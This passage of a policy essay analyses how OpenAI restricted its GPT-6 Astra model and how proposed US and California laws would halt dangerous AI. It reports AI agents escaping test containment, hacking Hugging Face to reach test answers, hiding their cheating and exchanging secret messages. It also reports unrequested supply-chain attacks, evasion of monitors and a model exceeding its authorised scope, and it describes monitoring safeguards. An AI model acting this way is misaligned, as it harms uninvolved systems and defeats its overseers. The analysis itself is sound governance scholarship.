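In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risks.

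The delay had two causes, which are hard to separate. In July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The finding about Astra then triggered the strictest security rules for all work on that model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

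Correction continued during the pause, though more slowly. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work (alignment means making a model do what people intend) to the secure systems first. It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training. Automated detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine what the model did. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

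This fell short of the complete halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model. OpenAI kept training Astra on a smaller scale under tighter controls. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run, for future versions of Astra, and four days later it formally designated Astra as Critical. The company can argue that the duty to halt applied only after a designation, and that by then it had adequate safeguards. But in version 2 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In mid-August it was still promising a revision, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the designation, described the safeguards chosen for this one model. OpenAI was therefore designing the safeguards and deciding how good they had to be in the same few weeks.

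### The evidence for Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of that score may reflect memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws.

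The most alarming evidence came from trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no hints. Within 29 hours, it broke through a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

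Irregular, an outside security company, got a less worrying result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That seems to fall short of the definition of Critical. OpenAI's experts may have got further because they used longer runs and more helpers. OpenAI relied on the more worrying result, which is some evidence that a developer can judge its own model strictly. But OpenAI gave up little by doing so, since the designation delayed the release by weeks and did not prevent it.

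### Public access and Daybreak

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get GPT-6 Astra first. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following days. All of them use a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI trained the model to refuse these requests and added classifiers that block large-scale searches for flaws and attempts to chain several exploits into one attack. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses more requests.

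Security professionals can apply for fuller access through Daybreak, a programme that checks who they are and what work they are authorised to do. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks that called for a demonstration exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous. With the programme's Daybreak Blue level of access, it completed 92%. For red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system to find its weaknesses, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue is still restricted, and with it Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI initially kept the most advanced work for a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue later.

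This measure is much narrower than the Commerce Department's order. OpenAI limited one group of abilities and left the model available for everything else, and it selected users by identity and purpose, whereas Commerce had used nationality. As Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI applied different safeguards to the same weights. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might still interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but an API task stops.

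OpenAI describes the limits as a stage. It intends to permit more defensive work as its safeguards become more precise and its checks on users stronger, but this plan sets no test for lifting the restriction. Meanwhile, OpenAI continues to make corrections, since it can see which requests its safeguards block by mistake and which jailbreaks get through. Before launch, four outside red-teaming companies had found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself had found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

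### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The safeguards have to handle both malicious users and a model that attacks something without being asked. OpenAI's results for Astra on the second danger were very good. One experiment gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut in the test equipment, which the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra did less well in another test when it met everyday obstacles such as an "access denied" message. It tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

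The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got the opposite ranking when it tested Astra before release, in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on, so that the damage spreads to them. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* adds that in a minority of cases, Astra did this even when the instructions made the limits of the task explicit.

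The two results can both be correct. The British figure counts completed attacks, so it combines willingness with skill, and Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded. OpenAI's figure counts attempts against two planted targets in unusually hard problems. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in such tests did not establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. Astra may also behave better when it recognises a test. Futurum Group reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found Astra substantially more likely than Sol to note in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

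The 29.2% measures how much depends on the public version's protections, not how often that version attacks somebody. Those protections include classifiers and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can pause or end a session. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene after the harm has happened. For one kind of API request, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the session. OpenAI also found that Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than Sol, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. Somebody who stole the weights could run the model without any of these protections, so OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of it.

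### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names the model as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

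OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding it Critical, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it used its abilities. OpenAI's framework allows for this, because a Critical model needs safeguards against acting on its own, and a model that ignores its limits weakens them. But a law that restricted models by ability alone would give a regulator no reason to treat the two differently.

In some ways, the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to routine correction than to the restriction on GPT-6 Astra. Customers kept the earlier model, and the decision resembled a use of the power OpenAI gave itself after the GPT-4o episode to block a launch over bad behaviour. But it was more serious than routine correction because an agent that oversteps its authority can damage other people's systems.

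OpenAI reportedly planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further training. A base model is the network after its first and longest stage of training, before developers teach it how to behave as a product. If OpenAI does reuse it, the restriction will have applied only to the product name, and most of what the company spent on the weights will go into a later release. Reusing it may be sensible. If the overstepping came from later stages of training, improving those stages could remove it, and discarding the base would waste a lot of computing. But OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in its earliest training, so it evidently believes that some habits begin there. A successor built on the same base would need tests for the specific fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

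OpenAI's framework requires a full review of every frontier model the company plans to release, which would include a new flagship. Incremental updates and distilled models need a fresh review only if their abilities have grown unexpectedly, so a bad habit inherited from an earlier model would not trigger one by itself. The company's internal controls apply more widely, because they require encryption and monitoring for all Astra-based models, whatever OpenAI calls them. If OpenAI shelves a release, the weights therefore remain under these controls, and staff can still study, alter and reuse them.

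Models can also be dangerous during training. On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Unlike the limits on Daybreak, this pause interrupted some of the testing developers use to find and correct faults. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, which should make it easier to halt one job without halting them all.

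### Who can change the rules

OpenAI has changed its rules before, dropping persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that these harms did not fit its definition of severe and that other policies covered them. That may be right, but the Safety Advisory Group only recommends changes to the framework. The chief executive decides on them, as he does on releases, so he can rewrite the rules meant to restrain him, subject to the board.

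The standard is also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the attention to models acting on their own inside the company but called the High standard "super vague". The framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the critique objects that this would fit any level of danger because the framework does not say how much assurance is enough. The critique also found little in the security rules to hold the company accountable. Outsiders can read many of Astra's test results, but they have no fixed threshold for checking the conclusion that its safeguards were sufficient.

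Competition adds pressure to relax the rules. Under the framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3 of its equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under version 3 Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

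The written promises have been a poor guide to what the companies did. OpenAI retained its promise to halt but carried it out only in part. Anthropic withdrew its promise. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any security incident. Both companies were willing to slow down in 2026, but neither was obliged to do so again.

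There are still good reasons to let the developer act first. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of reaching it, and its staff could inspect the model's reasoning, run trials lasting more than a day and restrict particular abilities. In June, Commerce had a report from a competitor's researchers and a licensing power poorly suited to the problem. But the developer need not also make the final decision. An outside body could check the evidence afterwards and decide whether a restriction may end, while engineers continue to patch and retrain the model. OpenAI (2026) already applies the relevant parts of its framework to its duties under Californian and European law in a separate document published in May, though it says that some of its internal practices go beyond what those laws require.

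In a proposal that InfoCom reported on 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared capability thresholds and for developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds one. They argued that shared standards would stop cautious companies from losing ground. OpenAI says it lost ground itself when it paused training without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards. Altman and Brockman prefer to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

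## The AI Kill Switch Act and other federal bills

Neither restriction so far rested on a law written for dangerous AI models. The Commerce Department adapted export rules to reach Fable 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra under a policy that its chief executive can rewrite. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government a power designed for restricting such models. One of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, is short and specific enough to test against real cases. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu claimed in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would address the problems behind both the Fable 5 order and the July break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill's text gives that claim little support.

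### Who the Kill Switch Act covers

The bill applies to companies that meet three tests. The company must operate an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that contains such a system. It must offer the technology to third parties through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or shares a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

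These tests measure the size of a business, while OpenAI's framework starts from what a model can do. Cost and revenue are easier to check than a model's abilities. But computing gets cheaper, so in a few years a company may be able to build a model as capable as today's for less than $100 million, which the bill would not cover.

The revenue test could exempt nearly every new model in its first year if the $500 million has to come from that particular model. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so neither had earned anything in 2025. Under this reading, neither developer would have had any duties over its new model until 2027 at the earliest. A court would probably add up the revenue from all of a company's qualifying models to avoid this result. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also settle the point, since the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions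 of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

### Standing duties, graduated measures and emergency orders

The bill has three main parts, which differ in when they apply and how binding they are. In the table, "inference" means running a trained model to produce answers.

| Part of the bill | When it applies | What it involves | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
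| Standing duties | At all times | Keep the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down; report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it | The Secretary must impose these duties by rule |
| Graduated measures | On evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident | Throttle the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power; disable or restrict a capability; suspend the system; shut it down; move operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version | The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take them |
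| Emergency order | After the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | Any proportionate action, including a full shutdown | The company must obey, even while it appeals |

The graduated measures resemble those in O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the bill uses the paper's phrase "deployment corrections". Lieu's office says the bill would "authorize and establish" a graduated framework, but the Secretary could consider the framework and reject it. If the Secretary adopted it, companies would have to be able to throttle a model or disable one of its abilities. The bill does not say who would decide that a risk was credible, and it gives the Secretary no express power to order anything on evidence of such a risk alone. This gap is serious because limits on a single ability, like those OpenAI placed on Astra, harm customers far less than a shutdown. Anthropic, which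 objects to laws centred on shutdown, has proposed narrower cut-offs to California.

For an emergency order, the Secretary acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (technical records of the system's behavior). It must also warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. The government then verifies compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

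The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issuance. Penalties are up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The company must first receive notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher maximum, penalties for 25 days of violations would total $500 million, which is also the revenue threshold for a company to be covered by the bill.

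In June, Lutnick gave Anthropic no reason for his order and did not formally consult any other department. Under the bill, the Secretary would have to consult two other officials and explain the finding to Congress. But only the company could use the bill's appeal procedure, although a customer challenged the June order in court. The public might also learn little, because the bill exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information laws.

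An emergency order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for lifting it. The company must at least preserve the weights, which protects the evidence and leaves engineers a model to repair. But they cannot test a repair without running the model, and an order to "stop inference" might cover the developer's own test machines. A careful Secretary would cut off customers and let the developer keep running the model internally, but the bill does not require this. An exemption for supervised repair would solve the problem with little downside. Commerce eventually made a similar exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees in its restriction on Mythos 5.

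### What counts as an incident

The emergency procedure depends on the term "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four kinds of event. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

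The requirement that an incident "has occurred" is a low threshold, because only one of the four kinds of incident requires any harm. A programming assistant that hides a failed step from a monitor would meet it by concealing an action. On a loose reading, even GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 might qualify, since the model was in effect pursuing users' approval, which OpenAI had not intended. An order has to be proportionate, so faults like these would hardly justify a shutdown. But companies would have to report them all, and the department could receive so many reports of routine bugs that the serious cases would be hard to find.

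A model can also be very dangerous without causing a covered incident. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws by phrasing their requests in the right way. No one has reported that the model hid anything, hurt anyone or resisted shutdown. A determined Secretary might argue that a jailbroken model is behaving contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill lists as an example of lost control. Anthropic could reply that the model was pursuing the user's goal and the researchers were testing it. If that reply succeeded, the government would have had to wait for a large loss or go back to export law, so the bill does not clearly solve the problem that Lieu's office cited.

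### The Hugging Face incident

*AI Kill Switch* (Nairametrics, 2026) summarises OpenAI's first account of the break-in, published on 21 July. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model found several vulnerabilities and linked them into one attack. It ran from OpenAI's research environment into the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users, where the models reached test solutions stored in a database. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other publicly available services, according to *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (MeriTalk, 2026).

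The models were running as agents, programs that act towards a goal with little supervision. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand of them escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders adds in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that they sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages.

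The bill lists both concealment and an unintended goal, but a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the setting, "an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", and asks whether the bill would cover such an incident.

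The government could reasonably argue that this would be a covered incident. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not one. The government would say the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers would point to the words "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined and does not limit to controlled environments. The evaluation was still running, and the agents were attacking Hugging Face because of it. The wording probably favors OpenAI, though a judge might hesitate to treat the hacking of an uninvolved company as part of a test. If OpenAI won, it would avoid the duty to report and the emergency order, since both depend on a covered incident.

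The timing may explain the poor fit. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors seem to have written most of the text with other dangers in mind. The exclusion is sensible in purpose, because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if every successful attempt counted as an incident. The sponsors could still avoid discouraging tests by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

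Other incidents make this worth fixing. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from outside companies' evaluation environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access. All of these incidents began as tests, so a broad reading of the exclusion would exclude most of the break-ins that made lawmakers want a kill switch.

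An order might also have come too late. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and the bill's 15-day reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also feared that everyone would aim for the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

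Thierer's point about speed is a convincing objection to the emergency order but a much weaker one to the standing duties. A company that discovers a rogue agent needs a working switch at once, and it can use the switch without waiting for the federal government. OpenAI built its central stop control only after another model had escaped its limits in September, and a legal duty might have led it to do so sooner. Thierer's worry about minimum standards is more plausible, because the bill requires a company to have a switch but doesn't say how quickly or reliably it must work. The Secretary could set those requirements in the annual rules.

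### In-house and open-weight models

A laboratory that builds a powerful model and uses it only for its own research falls outside the bill, because it offers nothing to third parties. The bill is less clear about companies that also have public products. If those products bring the whole company under the bill, its duties could extend to every model that cost more than $100 million, released or not. If each model must meet the tests separately, unreleased models are not covered. Broadband Breakfast adopts this narrower reading, and Lieu's office likewise wrote of incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue. Under this reading, the more capable of the two models at Hugging Face would have been outside the bill even without the exclusion for testing.

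Publishers of open-weight models may well escape coverage too. Offering a file for download is not obviously similar to running a hosted service, and a publisher that gives its model away may earn far less than $500 million from it. A large cloud company that sells access to the same model could meet every test, even though it did not train the model. It could shut down the model on its own servers, but not the copies on other people's machines.

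For a publisher that does qualify, perhaps because it also sells access, the duty to be able to "shut down such technology" is ambiguous. If the duty covers only the copies the company runs, the company can comply, but downloaded copies will keep working. If it covers every copy, nobody can comply after publishing the weights, and the bill implicitly bans open release by large companies. The Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions, which leaves a very large question to an official. Lieu seems to be thinking mainly of closed models. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases the urgency on "advanced closed-weight models" that were already hacking other companies.

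### Powers to act before an incident

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would let the government act earlier. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could restrict an unreleased model and would not have to wait for an incident. But "imminent" and "catastrophic" are strict conditions. A break-in at one company might not meet them, and Commerce would have struggled to apply them to Fable 5 if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report. The bill also requires audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments, so the Secretary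 would already be receiving evidence from routine monitoring before issuing an order.

According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, senators were negotiating in September a government power to block the release of models it considered unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean.

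Blocking a release is less disruptive than a shutdown because no business depends on the new model yet, and the developer can keep repairing it internally. But a power limited to releases does not address dangers that arise in training or testing, where the Hugging Face attack began.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, which depends in large part on the role of the courts. If officials had to persuade a judge before blocking a model, a company could release it in the meantime unless the law also provided for a temporary halt. If the company had to sue after a block, the model would stay off the market during the case, and the company might lose most of its lead over competitors in a few months. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators were also fighting over who should run the safety tests and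 that they had published no text. The measure would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved.

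Sanders and Casar's case implies that restricting one model at a time is too little, though they do not say so directly. Their statement of 3 September pointed out that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently escaped control and hacked other companies. A failure that appears at three developers is probably a fault of current methods, and withdrawing one model leaves the others in use and their successors in training. The sponsors also quoted the three companies' earlier promises to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accused them of racing ahead anyway. In a later statement, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compared AI development to a car racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough.

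This argument has some merit. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but reportedly planned to train its next model on the same base, so restricting a product by name may not stop the underlying work. The sponsors went too far in saying that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour its promise, since OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August, although it alone decided when to resume.

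A general pause could also stop work that makes existing models safer, because developers correct many faults by further training. The one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not specify whether such training could continue. It does say that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so the sponsors evidently expect some correction. The department would then oversee work that the Kill Switch Act leaves to engineers. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the weights of the model it shuts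 down.

The definition of superintelligence matters because systems that meet it could have to be destroyed, but descriptions of it differ. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under their statement of 23 September, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Both also include systems capable of disempowering humanity. Crowell & Moring lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without permission. The agents at Hugging Face had already entered secured systems without permission. If that ability alone met the definition, the ban would apply to models that companies were already selling, and the department might have to supervise their destruction.

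### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the Sanders-Casar bill also remained in committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. He gained influence on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus.

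The Senate draft had made the least progress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators would manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. The FRONTIER Act might lose its Republican author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal rules, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

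Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the ideas under discussion on 4 December, but found no clear consensus on which could be included in a final law.

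## Anthropic's proposal to California for court orders and narrower cut-offs

The senators negotiating a federal power to block models had not agreed on whether officials should need a judge's permission first. In a letter of 15 October 2026 to California Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic proposed that courts decide whether a model is dangerous enough to stop, and that independent evaluators look for catastrophic risks inside AI companies. For smaller problems, it prefers cutting off a single agent or customer.

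On 18 September, Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend stronger safety rules by 16 November. One question was whether to require developers to be able to switch their models off. OpenAI sent its own letter on 20 October, and *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares the two companies' proposals.

### From an evaluator's finding to a court order

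Anthropic's process starts with large developers publishing a report on the risks of their models at least every six months, according to Infobae. The reports would also cover models a company uses only internally, if these are much more capable than its public ones. Independent evaluators would then check the company's claims. They would have access comparable to what banks give external auditors, except to sensitive customer data and technical details unrelated to risk.

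An evaluator who found a serious danger could report it to the state attorney general. If the attorney general concluded that catastrophic harm was imminent, the state could ask a court to suspend customers' use of the model, the company's internal use of it, or its further development. The evaluator, the attorney general and the judge would all have to be persuaded, whereas in June the Commerce Department both judged the danger and imposed the restriction.

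Anthropic (2026) had worked out much of this in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the federal government. Under one option in the framework, an agency could act only if the developer failed to complete or publish the required reports, the evaluator lacked independence or qualifications, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or the evaluator found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

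The framework also suggests that, in an imminent catastrophe, the agency could impose a provisional measure before a court has ruled. The measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This resembles the pauses in the Covid-19 vaccine trials. It also solves a problem with the Kill Switch Act, whose emergency orders have no expiry date.

Suspending "further development" is the riskiest of the three measures because retraining is a form of development, so an order that stopped all work on a model would also stop its repair. Such an order would need the same exemption for supervised repair as an order under the Kill Switch Act. If the danger arose during training, as it did with an OpenAI model in September, the judge might also have to stop the training and allow only the work needed to find the cause.

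### The harm threshold in the federal draft

In a draft federal bill, Anthropic had already put numbers on how "catastrophic" a risk has to be. It showed the draft to a few congressional offices, and the press obtained it in mid-October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

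Safety advocates were furious about the bill, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic, which had a reputation for promoting safety, suddenly found itself on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the threshold is far too high, because the break-in at Hugging Face caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage and so would not have triggered anything. This is partly wrong, because the draft covers foreseeable danger, so officials would not have to wait for the harm to occur, and it separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. But thezvi has a point about blocking. After the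 break-in, the government could have shown that OpenAI's agents would attack a company without permission, but it would have been much harder to prove that a billion-dollar loss was imminent.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He wrote that a court should apply a meaningful standard of proof, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared this to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants.

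That comparison supports faster action than the critics saw in the draft. As thezvi points out, US workplace-safety law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. The order lasts at most five days, and then the employer gets a hearing. A similar rule for AI would leave the decision to a judge without letting the model keep running through weeks of argument. thezvi would go further and let officials take the model down before going to court, because some AI disasters may be irreversible. For those cases, Anthropic's option of a provisional measure that lapses seems a reasonable compromise.

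It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented the June order against Fable 5. Business Today reports that the draft would stop Commerce from shutting down a model unilaterally and bar every other federal agency from halting one independently. Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace export controls. Both could be accurate, since the June letter formally required a licence for foreigners and Anthropic itself switched the models off for everyone. But if Commerce could still send such a letter, it would have little reason to go to court.

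### Cutting off one agent or one customer

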